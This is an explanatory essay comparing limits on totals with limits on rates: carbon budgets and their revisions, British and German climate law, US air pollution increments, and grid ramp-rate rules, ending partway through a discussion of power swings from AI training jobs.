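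The estimate of past warming matters even more. Its likely range is 1.0 to 1.5 °C, and an error of 0.1 °C changes the budget by 220 Gt, more than the central estimate itself. When Forster and colleagues include further sources of uncertainty, such as warming still to come from past emissions, some budgets for low warming limits and high odds of meeting them become negative, which would mean the world has already emitted more than they allow. IGCC's *Summary of Key Findings* (2026), the short version for decision makers, gives the 130 Gt figure without any of these ranges.

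### Revising the budget

The central estimate at the start of 2025 was also 130 Gt, so the estimated budget did not shrink over the year even though the world emitted about 42 Gt. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* explains that human-caused warming had risen less than scientists expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. This was partly because a new version of a temperature dataset slightly lowered the estimate of past warming.

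At 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 Gt, a revision of only 0.019 °C is enough to offset 42 Gt, or one year of global emissions.

Since 2020, however, corrections have mostly lowered the budget. The IPCC's last major report put it at about 500 Gt from the start of 2020, and it has since fallen by 370 Gt. Emissions used up about 250 Gt of that. Recalculation removed the other 120 or so, mainly because newer models project more warming as the air gets cleaner.

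Each revision is scientifically reasonable, but together they weaken the budget as a limit. A government that would rather wait can hope for another favourable correction, and an unfavourable one may cancel the savings from another government's deep cuts. Radiation regulators have a similar problem, since estimates of the harm per sievert have changed over the decades, but they keep the dose limit fixed between reviews. The carbon budget has no such fixed period. Revisions matter more when the remaining budget is small. A correction of 40 Gt is nearly a third of what is left for 1.5 °C, but a small fraction of the 1,050 Gt left for 2 °C.

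### How climate policy came to have a level and no rate

The economist William Nordhaus suggested 2 °C as a limit in the 1970s, possibly before anyone else. He observed that warming of more than 2 or 3 °C would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years. According to Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014), the remark was tangential to his papers.

About 25 scientists whom UN bodies had asked for advice made a fuller proposal in *Targets and indicators of climatic change* (Rijsberman and Swart, 1990). They wanted indicators for both the "rate and extent" of change, and offered two levels of warming. They expected that ecosystems might respond rapidly and unpredictably above 1 °C, and that the risk of grave damage would rise quickly above 2 °C. They also proposed a rate limit of 0.1 °C a decade, which was demanding because the IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* of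 the same year predicted about 0.3 °C a decade if emissions continued to grow as usual.

Five years later the German government's advisory council on global change, WBGU, combined limits on the level of warming, the rate of warming and cumulative emissions. Its *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995), a statement for the first UN climate conference in Berlin, worked backwards from tolerable harm to permitted emissions.

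The council set its ceiling by taking the warmest average temperature in the recent geological past, 16.1 °C, and adding half a degree to be generous. The resulting limit of 16.6 °C was 1.3 °C above the 1995 temperature and about 2 °C above the pre-industrial one.

The council limited the rate of warming to 0.2 °C a decade, for economic and ecological reasons. Most studies estimated that warming at about that rate would cost 1 to 2% of world output, but they left out droughts, floods and storms. The council thought that including these could raise the cost to 5%, which it considered the most that society could bear. Its ecological reasoning started from research suggesting that ecosystems would have trouble adapting to more than 0.1 °C a decade. The council doubled that figure so as not to seem too pessimistic.

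It also tightened the rate limit as the ceiling came nearer. In the last degree below the ceiling, the permitted rate in °C a decade was

$$r = 0.2\sqrt{T_{\max}-T}.$$

This limits the rate of warming to 0.14 °C a decade when half a degree remains before the ceiling, and to zero at the ceiling. It is consistent with the later finding on rate-induced tipping that a system near its limit tolerates only slower change.

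WBGU calculated from these two limits that all future emissions could total just under 1,600 Gt of carbon, or about 5,900 Gt of CO2. It found that very different emission paths could fit within this total. In one, emissions fell by almost 1% a year after a short transition. In another, they kept growing for nearly 30 years and then had to drop by about 40% within a few years. Total emissions over two centuries were almost the same in both, at 802 and 820 Gt of carbon, but the council rejected the second path as unworkable.

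Governments adopted a limit on the level of warming but not on its rate. In 1996 the European Union's environment ministers declared that warming should not exceed 2 °C. They gave "the very high rate of change" as one of their reasons (Cointe, Ravon and Guérin, 2011, *2°C*), but set no limit on it. The 1992 UN climate convention also implies a rate limit without giving a number, since it calls for stabilising greenhouse gases within a time-frame that lets ecosystems adapt naturally.

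The 2 °C level then spread through summit declarations to the UN's Cancún Agreements of 2010. The 1.5 °C level has a later, separate origin. DeSmog (2022) traces it to a demand that small island states and the least developed countries made at a UN conference in 2008, because they expected 2 °C of warming to put some of their territory under water. The subtitle of Carbon Brief's history calls 2 °C "climate change's speed limit", which is somewhat misleading because 2 °C limits the level of warming, not its rate.

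### Why the rate limit lapsed

The rate limit seems to have fallen out of use without anyone formally abandoning it, probably in part because it would have required immediate action. In 1996, warming of 2 °C was decades away, so a government could endorse that ceiling without changing anything that year. Cointe and colleagues find that before the 2009 Copenhagen summit, negotiators discussed a linked set of targets for temperature, concentrations and emissions, but could agree only on 2 °C, which was the easiest to understand and also the vaguest and least directly binding. With warming forecast at 0.3 °C a decade, a limit of 0.1 °C a decade would have been hard to endorse without acting immediately.

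The rate is also hard to measure because natural swings such as El Niño affect it. The observed rate of warming fell from 0.37 °C a decade in 2010–2019 to 0.30 °C in 2016–2025, but Forster and colleagues estimate that the human-caused rate barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.27 °C a decade. A regulator who relied on observed temperatures alone would have reported an improvement even though human-caused warming had not slowed. Estimating the human-caused rate requires statistical models, and the likely range is still 0.2 to 0.4 °C a decade.

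Governments also cannot bring the rate of warming down quickly. Cointe and colleagues quote an IPCC estimate that about half the warming of the early 21st century would have happened even if greenhouse gas concentrations had stopped rising in 2000. A strict limit on the rate would also count against some good policies, such as cutting sulphur pollution, which saves lives but speeds up warming for a time.

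These are real difficulties, though for CO2 there is a way round them. If warming is proportional to total emissions, then the rate of warming is proportional to yearly emissions:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} \approx \kappa\,\frac{dE}{dt}.$$

Limiting warming from CO2 to 0.1 °C a decade is therefore the same as capping CO2 emissions at about 22 Gt a year, or 44 Gt for a limit of 0.2 °C. Countries already report yearly emissions. But by the time scientists had established that warming rises in a straight line with cumulative emissions, negotiators had settled on a temperature level, and the cumulative budget followed directly from that level.

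Human-caused warming is now 0.27 °C a decade, nearly three times the 1990 limit and about a third above the 1995 limit. The excess is larger under WBGU's sliding rule. Human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025, 0.63 °C below a 2 °C ceiling, so the rule permits 0.16 °C a decade.

That doesn't prove the limit was right. WBGU's formula implies that today's warming costs about 14% of world output, far more than most economists estimate, and the council itself called the formula an educated guess. The 0.1 °C figure for ecosystems was also a rough average over species that adapt at very different speeds. But the budget doesn't address the concern behind the limit. Under it, the world could emit the remaining 1,050 Gt for 2 °C in ten years or in fifty, although the faster path would give forests, farms and perhaps the Atlantic circulation much less time to adjust.

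### Who may spend the budget

The 130 Gt has not been divided among countries. Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target, and no institution adds up the targets and sends them back if they exceed the total.

In 1995 WBGU compared several proposals for dividing the budget among countries. If every country cut by the same percentage, those that had polluted most would keep the largest shares. If poor countries could stay at their current emissions, rich ones would have to cut faster. Equal shares per person would be harder still on rich countries, and a rule that also allowed for poor countries' need to develop would leave rich countries with almost none of the budget. WBGU thought the chance of governments adopting that last rule was close to zero.

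WBGU's *Solving the climate dilemma* proposed a binding global budget of 750 Gt of CO2 from fossil fuels up to 2050, for a two-thirds chance of staying within 2 °C. Governments did not adopt this budget.

If 130 Gt were shared equally among some 8.2 billion people, each would get about 16 tonnes. In WBGU's 1995 figures, the average North American emitted 20 tonnes a year and the average Indian 0.7. At those rates, 16 tonnes would last the North American less than ten months and the Indian more than twenty years.

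### Britain's five-year budgets

A national law can set the size and timing of a country's emissions limits, which the global budget leaves open. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to set a legal cap on the country's total greenhouse gas emissions for each five-year period, about twelve years before the period begins. The independent Climate Change Committee recommends the cap and reports on progress. It bases its recommendation mainly on a feasible path to the country's 2050 target, so annual revisions of the global budget do not change the British one.

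The caps fall from 3,018 million tonnes (Mt) of CO2 equivalent for 2008–2012 to 965 Mt for 2033–2037. The committee recommended 535 Mt for 2038–2042, and the Act gave ministers until 30 June 2026 to set the cap for that period in law.

Britain met its first three budgets with 36, 384 and 391 Mt to spare. Some of the surplus came from policy, especially the closing of coal power stations. The recession after 2008 and the pandemic also contributed, so people disagreed about what should happen to the surplus.

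The Act limits borrowing much more tightly than banking. Ministers may borrow no more than 1% of the next budget. For the current period, 2023–2027, that is about 17 Mt, or roughly two weeks' emissions at the rate the budget allows. But they may bank an entire surplus after taking the committee's advice. Carrying 391 Mt into the current period would raise its cap from 1,950 to 2,341 Mt, a fifth more than Parliament approved.

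The committee has repeatedly advised against banking. It reasons that a surplus from a recession is luck, and that using it later would let the country fall behind the path to 2050. But in 2019 ministers carried 88 Mt forward to allow for changes in how statisticians count emissions. The general case for banking is that a firm or country that cannot carry over its unused allowance has less reason to cut emissions early. That case is weaker where the surplus was accidental, and weaker still where the holder of the allowance also decides whether to bank it.

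The penalty for exceeding a budget is mild. The government must explain to Parliament how it will make up the excess in later periods. But the courts have acted before a budget was exceeded. In 2022 and 2024, the High Court found the government's plans for meeting future budgets unlawful, partly because ministers had too little information about whether the policies would work. The judges could order a better plan but not lower emissions, and no one has even that much power over the global budget.

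### The German ruling

Germany's Constitutional Court went further in March 2021 and treated early use of the carbon budget as a question of rights. The country's 2019 climate law set yearly emission limits up to 2030, when emissions were to be 55% below their 1990 level, but had few provisions for later years. Several young people, among others, complained that this left the hardest cuts to them.

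The judges considered an estimate from another group of government advisers, who put Germany's share of the global budget at 6.7 Gt of CO2 from 2020. Emissions at the levels the law allowed would use up nearly all of it by 2030. The court reasoned that almost everything people do still involves some CO2, so a generation that had no budget left might face severe restrictions on its freedom. It ordered the legislature to set out the reductions after 2030 in more detail.

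The court did not make the 6.7 Gt budget binding. It considered the figure too uncertain to show that the 2030 target was itself unconstitutional, but good enough to show that the law shifted a large burden into the future. Within months parliament raised the 2030 target to 65% and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The ruling suggests that a disputed budget can carry some legal weight, at least where a court has to judge how effort is distributed over time and can leave the exact total open.

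### Delay and overshoot

Oliver Geden, a German climate policy researcher, has argued since the mid-2010s that budgets make delay too easy. A budget limits total emissions but does not specify what anyone must do this year. When politicians miss a deadline, their advisers find a new path that still fits the budget, usually by assuming that later generations will remove CO2 from the air. The target always appears to be just within reach, so no government has to admit it has failed.

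Delaying emissions cuts by a year seems to matter little until the carbon budget is nearly gone. Suppose emissions fall in a straight line from 42 Gt a year to zero. The world then emits half of 42 Gt times the number of years, so a budget $B$ lasts $2B/42$ years. For an even chance of limiting warming to 2 °C, that is 50 years, and a year's delay at full emissions shortens the time left for the decline to 48 years. For 1.5 °C, it is just over six years, and a year's delay cuts that to about four.

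Glen Peters, a climate scientist in Norway, raised a different objection in 2018. One method of calculating the carbon budget for 1.5 °C left room for twenty more years of emissions at the then-current rate, and under another the budget had already run out. He thought both results were defensible and concluded that policy should stop relying on a single number.

Defenders of the budget have answered Peters partly by changing how they calculate it. Forster and colleagues use a method from 2019 that separates past warming, the response to CO2, other gases, delayed warming and feedbacks. Two teams that disagree can now find the term on which they differ, which makes the revisions easier to understand but no smaller. A better reply is that some conclusions hold for any budget. If warming follows total emissions, net emissions have to reach zero before warming stops, whether 30 or 480 Gt remain.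 That conclusion does not depend on the latest temperature dataset, and WBGU had reached nearly the same one in 1995.

Geden's objection is harder to answer within a global budget. Overshoot means going past the limit and returning later, but no one enforces the return, and it has no deadline. Reversing 0.1 °C of excess warming would require removing about 220 Gt of CO2 from the air, more than five years of current emissions. Even that may not be enough, because although Forster and colleagues treat a tonne removed as cancelling a tonne emitted, they warn that this holds less well in some models when the overshoot is large. Lowering the temperature would also not restore melted ice or extinct species.

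The British law addresses part of the objection by dividing the total into short periods and allowing almost no borrowing between them, so a government cannot leave all its cuts to the 2040s without first breaking several budgets. It can still choose weak policies for a budget that falls due after the next election, so the most useful disputes so far have been about the plans for meeting the budgets.

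## Permitted increments of air pollution in clean areas

American air pollution law also started with level limits. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national standards for the concentration of common pollutants in outdoor air. Areas that exceeded a standard had to improve, but the standards alone would have let pollution in much cleaner areas rise for decades until it reached the limit. A lawsuit over this gap led to the prevention of significant deterioration programme, which also limits how far clean air may worsen from a recorded baseline.

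### The 1972 ruling

In early 1972 EPA was about to approve the states' plans for meeting the standards. Its regulations required only that plans for clean areas keep pollution from exceeding the standards. The agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, had told Congress he believed he had no power to require more. The Sierra Club and three other environmental groups sued to stop him from approving such plans.

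In *Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus*, Judge Pratt (1972) agreed with the groups. The Act's first stated purpose was to "protect and enhance" the nation's air, and according to a Senate report on the bill, clean areas should stay as clean as practicable. EPA's regulations also contradicted each other. Under one, the standards did not permit significant deterioration anywhere, while another let states plan for it. Pratt granted a preliminary injunction, partly because the damage from dirtier air might be irreversible.

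An appeals court affirmed the ruling, and an equally divided Supreme Court left it in force in June 1973. But Pratt had not said how much deterioration was significant, so EPA had to choose a figure. In *Up in Smoke*, Guilbert (1974) accused the agency of responding with delay and attrition. EPA published its rules in December 1974. Litigation over them lasted until 1977, when Congress wrote the programme into the Act, broadening and generally tightening it (*Prevention of Significant Deterioration*).

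### Three classes of area

Congress put certain large parks and wilderness areas in Class I, where the smallest increases in pollution are allowed, and all other clean areas in Class II. A state can move some areas into Class III, which allows more industrial development, if the governor and local governments representing most of the residents agree. Apparently no state had done so by 2005 (Stensvaag, *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*).

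The U.S. Code's *Increments and ceilings* gives these increments, in micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³):

| Pollutant and averaging period | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide, one year | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Sulphur dioxide, 24 hours | 5 | 91 | 182 |
| Sulphur dioxide, 3 hours | 25 | 512 | 700 |
| Particles, one year | 5 | 19 | 37 |
| Particles, 24 hours | 10 | 37 | 75 |

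Pollution may exceed the 24-hour and 3-hour increments once a year. In 1993 EPA replaced the particle increments with ones for PM10, particles no more than 10 microns across. The annual PM10 increment is 4 in Class I and 17 in Class II. The agency later added increments for fine particles (PM2.5, up to 2.5 microns across), for which baselines date from October 2011 at the earliest.

The increment does not renew each year, though used increment becomes available again if emissions fall. The local ceiling is the baseline plus the increment, but it can never exceed the national standard. In Stensvaag's example, a Class II area with a PM10 baseline of 20 has a ceiling of 37, although the national annual standard at the time was 50. An area with a baseline of 40 could add only 10 before reaching that standard.

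The cleanest places therefore get the lowest ceilings. This is the programme's aim, but it also means that towns that polluted earlier get higher ceilings.

### When the count begins

In 1978 EPA chose a single baseline date for the whole country, 7 August 1977. The federal appeals court in Washington struck this down the next year in *Alabama Power Co. v. Costle*, because the Act ties the baseline to the first permit application in each area. Congress chose that rule because nobody had measured the air in many clean areas, and the first applicant could be required to measure it.

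Before that first application, small factories and traffic can grow without using any of the increment, but large plants begun after 6 January 1975 count in any case. EPA's lawyer objected that five small sources would count in one area and not in another, merely because a large plant had applied earlier in the first area. The court replied that Congress had understood and accepted this.

Developers can benefit greatly from a late start, because the baseline then includes pollution growth that the programme was meant to limit. Suppose the PM10 level is 20 and rises by 0.5 a year, and the permitted increment is 17. If the first large plant applies now, the ceiling is 37. If it applies in twenty years, the baseline is 30 and the ceiling is 47.

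The area's boundaries also determine where an application starts the count. If a whole state is one area, an application anywhere in it starts the count everywhere, but if each county is a separate area, the count starts only in the counties the plant's pollution reaches. States can also redraw the boundaries later. In Stensvaag's illustration, one plant applies in 1995 and another, elsewhere in the same state, in 1999. If the state splits the area in 2004, the baseline date around the second plant moves from 1995 to 1999, and four years of growth there no longer count. The Code of Federal Regulations limits this by prohibiting new boundaries that cut through the zone significantly affected by the plant that set the baseline. For PM10, that is the zone where the plant adds at least 1 µg/m³ to the annual average.

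### What an applicant must show

A company that wants to build a large plant in a clean area needs a permit first. It must install the best available pollution controls and show that its emissions will break neither the national standard nor the increment. Stensvaag (2006), in the second half of his study, describes the calculation:

1. List the sources whose emissions have changed since the baseline date, including small ones that needed no permit.
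2. Estimate how many tonnes a year each of them has added.
3. Run a dispersion model, which predicts how the pollution will spread and how much will reach the ground at each point.
4. Add the new plant's predicted contribution and compare the sum with the increment.

The first applicant in an area can usually skip the other sources, since the whole increment is still available.

The table below follows one spot in a Class II area with a PM10 baseline of 20. The first three contributions come from an illustration by Stensvaag, and the last two are added here to complete the example.

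| Change | Adds (µg/m³) | Increment used, of 17 | Level in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 0 | 20 |
| First new plant, 60 tons a year | 7 | 7 | 27 |
| Older plant, after the state relaxes its limit, 15 tons | 2 | 9 | 29 |
| Small and scattered sources, 25 tons | 3 | 12 | 32 |
| Second new plant | 4 | 16 | 36 |
| Third new plant (proposed) | 3 | 19 | 39 |

The state cannot permit the third plant, even though the pollution level would still be 11 below the national standard of 50. Under the standard alone, the state could have approved this plant and three more like it. The company can cut the plant's planned emissions by two thirds, persuade the owner of an existing plant to reduce emissions there, or build somewhere else.

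Building somewhere else may do little for the country's air as a whole. The company keeps every area within its limit while total emissions stay the same, much as an employer might divide a radiation dose among more workers. The increment, like other limits on a total, also does not spread growth over time.

### First come, first served

The Act does not say how to share an increment among companies. EPA (1978) gave the states nine months to write the programme into their plans, and said that in the meantime it would generally allocate increments first come, first served. It admitted that this "may not be adequate on a long-term basis" and urged states to find other methods. According to Stensvaag, the first-come, first-served approach remained in use almost everywhere.

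First-come, first-served allocation is simple to run, and it spares officials from comparing the merits of a paper mill and a power station. But it gives the increment to whoever is ready first, however little the plant is worth to the area. A company can also use it to block a competitor. If two competitors own oil shale in the same valley, the first to get a permit may use up the increment and keep the other from building.

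States may be stricter, and can refuse a plant or limit its size because it would leave too little of the increment for later growth. New York had a policy that no project should take more than 25% of the available annual increment without special clearance. If "available" means whatever is left, the first project could take 4.25 of 17 µg/m³, the second about 3.2, and so on. The increment would never run out completely, but less than 1 µg/m³ would remain after ten such projects. Elsewhere, officials often gave almost all of the increment to the first applicant. In 2001 EPA approved a relaxed limit for one fibreglass factory that models predicted would use 23.5 of the 30 µg/m³ allowed over 24 hours.

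When two states dispute an increment at their border, EPA's policy has been to give each state half. Countries have not agreed on any such rule for dividing the global carbon budget.

### Sources that need no permit

Small factories, wood stoves and cars use up the increment once the count has begun, but no one has to check whether there is room for them. Alaska's permit programme for small sources, which EPA approved in 1991, included no check of the increment. EPA accepted that a small source might get a permit even though it would break the limit, and expected the state to correct any violation later through its general plan.

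The limit applies directly to large plants, and to other sources only if the state acts. The next large applicant is mainly responsible for calculating how much of the increment is left, and may have to collect emissions data that aren't in any public record. If no large plant applies for fifteen years, small sources could use up the increment without anyone calculating the total.

Exemptions for small contributions from large plants have a similar effect. Under an EPA provision for fine particles, later the subject of *Circuit Court Decision on PM2.5 SILs and SMCs*, a plant in a Class II area passed the test automatically if it alone added less than 0.3 µg/m³ to the annual average. Ten plants that each added 0.29 µg/m³ at the same spot could all pass, although together they would add 2.9 µg/m³.

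### A limit that nobody measures

Permit officials keep an account of emissions since the baseline date and use models to convert the tonnes into concentrations. Under EPA's manual, they need not determine the baseline concentration itself. EPA has never run the programme by measuring the air at the start, measuring it again every few years and subtracting. In 1983 it found that Florida's method, which was based on an actual baseline concentration, did not follow EPA policy.

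EPA gave two reasons for this. A monitor cannot detect pollution from a plant that does not exist yet, so a permit decision needs a model. A monitor also cannot separate pollution that counts against the increment from pollution that is exempt. State governors may exempt dust from temporary construction work, for example, or pollution from new sources abroad. If the PM10 level rises by 10 and exempt sources cause 6 of that, the area has used only 4 of its increment of 17. The remaining 13 could raise the level to 43 instead of 37.

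Stensvaag accepts both points but doesn't think they justify giving up measurement. States also use models to design their plans for meeting the national standards, but then check the air with monitors. For the increments, the models are the only check, so an error in them could go unnoticed for years. He also found no written local ceiling in almost 30 years of federal notices, and proposes bringing the ceilings back.

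Stensvaag's sharpest criticism is that the models may use a plant's actual emissions instead of its permitted emissions. In an example that EPA published in 1980, a plant has permission to emit 600 tons of sulphur dioxide a year but emits only 300 because business is slow. When a second company applies, it may count the first plant at 300. Stensvaag supposes that 600 tons would use 16 µg/m³ of the increment and 300 tons would use 8. If the annual increment is 20, the second company could use the remaining 12. If business recovers, the first plant can lawfully return to 600 tons, which would bring the total to 28. EPA replied that counting every permit in full would block new plants because of pollution that existing plants would probably never emit. That is reasonable for any one plant, but a recovery is likely to raise production at many plants at once.

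Stensvaag concludes that EPA ran the programme to leave as much room as possible for industrial growth. He calls his conclusions "highly impressionistic" because he relied on published rules and cases rather than the many hundreds of permit files. His study is also twenty years old. It is better evidence of how the accounting can fail than of how often it has failed.

Craig Oren, another law professor and a critic of increments in general, objected in 1988 that few residents could follow the increment tracking that was supposed to help them judge whether a new plant needed tighter controls. The tracking relies on a model of how several plumes overlap, which is harder to follow than a reading from a monitor in their town.

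### The case for the programme

The programme's defenders can point to the purposes Congress set for it. The U.S. Code's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration of Air Quality* (2013) lists among them protecting health from pollution even where the air meets every national standard. If particles do some harm below the standard, holding an area at 37 instead of 50 prevents some illness. Another listed purpose is economic growth that preserves clean air, and the programme is meant to leave room for it by allowing some increase in pollution above the baseline.

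An increment also forces officials to make awkward refusals while the air is still clean. Under the national standard alone, they don't have to refuse anyone until the air is nearly as dirty as the law permits. With an increment, they have to decide earlier and before the company builds, when even a flawed model may do more good than an accurate monitor that shows the damage after the plant has opened.

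### Rule changes in 2026

Several changes in 2026 affect the permit system but leave the increments in the table unchanged. In May EPA proposed letting companies build some parts of a plant that emit nothing, such as certain foundations and office buildings, before they have a permit (National Law Review's *EPA Proposal Aims to Clarify Scope of Construction Activities* (2026)). This would save time, and National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026) singles out data centres as likely to benefit. But it is harder to refuse a permit once a company has spent money on the site.

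In July the appeals court in Washington upheld a 2020 rule on changes to existing plants. The rule lets a company subtract a project's emission cuts from its increases when working out whether the project needs a full review. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's NSR "Project Emissions Accounting" Rule* (2026) reports the challengers' objection that companies could bundle unrelated activities into one project to avoid review. The court did not rule out challenges to particular uses of the rule. Projects that avoid review can still use up the increment, but the company no longer has to model how much.

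A rule that EPA published in September prevents officials from reopening most construction permit decisions when they later issue a plant's operating permit. It applies where the public had a chance to comment on the construction permit and challenge it in court (Mondaq's *EPA Finalizes Rule Clarifying "Applicable Requirements" Under Title V Program* (2026)). The rule gives companies certainty but removes one opportunity to correct a bad estimate of the increment.

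However, the same appeals court rejected a challenge by states and industry groups to EPA's tougher national standard for fine particles (Lawrence, 2026, *EPA's tougher soot standard upheld in court*). No local ceiling can exceed the national standard, so a lower standard reduces the room for growth wherever the baseline plus the full increment would exceed it.

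## Ramp-rate limits on electricity grids

Many electricity grid operators limit how quickly a power station's output may change, whereas an air pollution increment limits only how much the air may worsen. Engineers call a change in power a ramp, and these ramp-rate limits cap the change in megawatts (MW) per minute. On a grid, the speed of a change often matters more than its size. A grid can run well with a power station at full output or switched off, but suddenly switching between the two can damage equipment or cut off customers.

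### Why speed matters

The wires of a grid store almost no electricity, so generators have to produce what customers are using at every moment. In the United States they spin in step to make current that alternates 60 times a second (60 hertz, or Hz). When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes out of the spinning machines, which slow down, and the frequency drops. A surplus speeds them up. Just after a sudden gap of $\Delta P$, the frequency changes at

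$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0}{2H}\,\frac{\Delta P}{S},$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $S$ is the capacity of the generators that are running, and $H$ is the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply that capacity. Suppose $H$ is 4 seconds. On an island with 2,500 MW of generators running, the sudden loss of 70 MW makes the frequency fall by 0.21 Hz a second. On a mainland grid of 75,000 MW, the same loss makes it fall by 0.007 Hz a second. If the frequency strays too far, protective equipment disconnects customers or generators.

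Reserve plants have to close the gap before then, but they also take time. Springer's *Integrating Large Flexible Loads* explains that ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, sends generators new instructions every five minutes and keeps a separate reserve for the moment-to-moment gaps that arise in between. According to the chip maker NVIDIA, generators need between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. The danger therefore comes from the speed of the change, as in rate-induced tipping. Losing 70 MW over an hour is routine, but losing it in a minute may be too fast for the reserve to cover.

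### Limits on wind and solar plants

Puerto Rico has a strict rule that a wind or solar plant may change its output by no more than 10% of its capacity per minute, up or down, whatever the weather. Solar Power Management's *Puerto Rico releases technical requirements for solar* attributes the island's technical requirements to its weak grid and the unsteady output of solar and wind power.

Texas lets a plant change its output by up to 20% a minute. The limit applies only when the plant is following an instruction from the grid operator ERCOT or returning to normal afterwards, so a solar plant that loses most of its output to a cloud does not break the rule.

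Ireland's grid code for wind farms has used two time windows at once to limit ramp rates. The grid operator can set one limit on the average rate of change over one minute and another on the average over ten, each between 1 and 30 MW a minute. A farm with limits of 10 and 5 MW a minute, respectively, could increase its output by 10 MW in one minute, but by no more than 50 MW in ten. The code allows a farm to exceed either limit when the wind drops.

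Texas and Ireland make these allowances because a plant owner can always slow a rise in output but not always a fall. A solar plant's electronics can limit how fast output rises when the sun comes out, though this leaves some electricity unsold. Slowing the fall when the sun goes in requires another source of power.

### A cloud over a 100 MW plant

Suppose a 100 MW solar plant is at full output under a ramp-rate limit of 10 MW a minute, and a cloud steadily cuts the panels' output to 30 MW over one minute. The plant may lower its supply to the grid only to 90 MW in that time, so a battery has to make up the difference.

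| Minutes since the cloud arrived | Solar output (MW) | Lowest supply allowed (MW) | Battery output (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 95 | 30 |
| 1 | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| 3 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| 5 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 7 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The battery's output rises to 60 MW and returns to zero after seven minutes. The energy it supplies is the area of that triangle:

$$\tfrac12 \times 60\ \text{MW} \times 7\ \text{min} = 210\ \text{MW-minutes} = 3.5\ \text{MWh}.$$

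Halving the limit to 5 MW a minute would raise the power needed only slightly, to 65 MW, but would more than double the energy needed, to about 7.6 MWh. A tighter rate limit therefore mostly requires a battery with more storage capacity.

A good forecast can replace the battery. If the operator knows six minutes ahead that the cloud is coming, the plant can start reducing its output by 10 MW a minute and be down to 40 MW when the cloud arrives. The plant gives up the same 3.5 MWh, but as electricity it could have generated and sold. If the forecast is wrong and the cloud doesn't arrive, the plant gives up that energy unnecessarily.

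PV Tech's *Puerto Rico introduces mandate for energy storage in new renewable projects* reports that the island expected developers to provide storage equal to 30% of a plant's capacity for frequency control, and another 45%, available for at least a minute, for ramp control. For the plant in the example, the 45 MW would cover a fall of 55 MW in a minute, but not the fall of 70 MW. The one-minute minimum is also too short, because 45 MW for a minute is 0.75 MWh, and holding the limit through a fall of 55 MW takes about 2 MWh. The plant could use the storage meant for frequency control, but the grid may need it at the same time.

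### Choosing the rate, and sharing the reserve

A sensible ramp limit depends on how quickly the rest of the grid can make up for lost output. Suppose an island's reserve plants can add a combined 40 MW a minute. If the same cloud bank might cover four 100 MW solar plants, each can safely lose up to 10 MW a minute. If the island builds four more that the same clouds might cover, the operator has to halve each plant's limit or double the reserve's ramp rate.

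A limit written as a percentage of each plant's own capacity does not make this adjustment. Solar Power Management reports that Puerto Rico was then aiming for 1,600 MW of renewable plants by 2017. At 10% a minute, those plants could lawfully cut their combined output by 160 MW a minute if they all ramped down together, and each new plant would raise that figure.

The outputs of solar plants rarely all change together, which is the main argument for a shared reserve instead of a limit on each plant. Under individual limits, one plant's battery may be discharging under a cloud while another's is charging as the sun returns, even though the two changes would have cancelled out on the grid without the batteries. Suppose 25 plants have independent one-minute changes in output, each with a standard deviation of 20 MW. To cover a change of three standard deviations, each plant needs its own reserve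 of 60 MW, for a total of 1,500 MW. The change in their combined output has a standard deviation of only $20\sqrt{25} = 100$ MW, so a shared reserve of 300 MW gives the same cover.

A shared reserve saves less money on an island, where one weather front can cover most of the plants. It also gives each owner less reason to steady their plant's output, unless the operator bills owners for the fluctuations they cause. For a large grid with scattered plants, the shared reserve still looks much cheaper.

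### Metering and enforcement

The meter for a ramp limit is normally at the connection point, where the plant joins the grid. The owner decides how to meet the limit on the plant's side of that point. The limit is usually a condition of connection, so the operator can refuse to connect a plant that fails its tests. This is a strong sanction, because by then the owner has paid for the plant.

Penalties for plants and customers already connected depend on how often the meter records. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) describes utilities that compare planned with actual power over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes and charge a penalty or order a cut when the difference is too large. Averages over such intervals can hide a fast ramp. If a plant loses 70 MW in one minute and regains it in the next, its five-minute average falls by only 14 MW.

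### Power swings in AI training

Customers can also ramp their power use, and the largest AI training jobs do so every few seconds. Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA attribute these swings to the way GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation, work in step. A single job can use more than 100,000 of them. Each GPU works on its own share of the data, then all of them pause to combine their results before the next round. They draw close to full power while calculating and close to idle power during the pause. Because they pause together, their swings add up to a total that can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts, whereas the swings of scattered solar plants would partly cancel.

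In the production job that Choukse and colleagues measured, most of the energy in the power swings lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz. Long transmission lines and neighbouring generators also tend to oscillate in this range, so a load that varies at the same frequency can amplify the oscillation. In January 2019 a faulty power station in Florida set off such an oscillation with a disturbance of about 200 MW, and it stopped only when the operators took the station offline. Choukse and colleagues also warn of damage to turbine shafts, but the natural frequencies they give for the shafts start at about 7 Hz, above most of the energy they measured.

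A limit in megawatts a minute is unsuitable for loads that fluctuate within seconds. A load that rises and falls smoothly over a 10 MW range once a second changes at up to 31 MW a second, or nearly 1,900 MW a minute, yet its average is the same every minute. Utilities therefore also restrict the size of short-term swings and their strength at particular frequencies.

Choukse and colleagues compare three remedies:

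- Software can give the GPUs pointless arithmetic during the pauses to keep their power up. Their version, Firefly, slowed training by less than 5%, but it wasted energy and took up a considerable share of the servers' ordinary processors.
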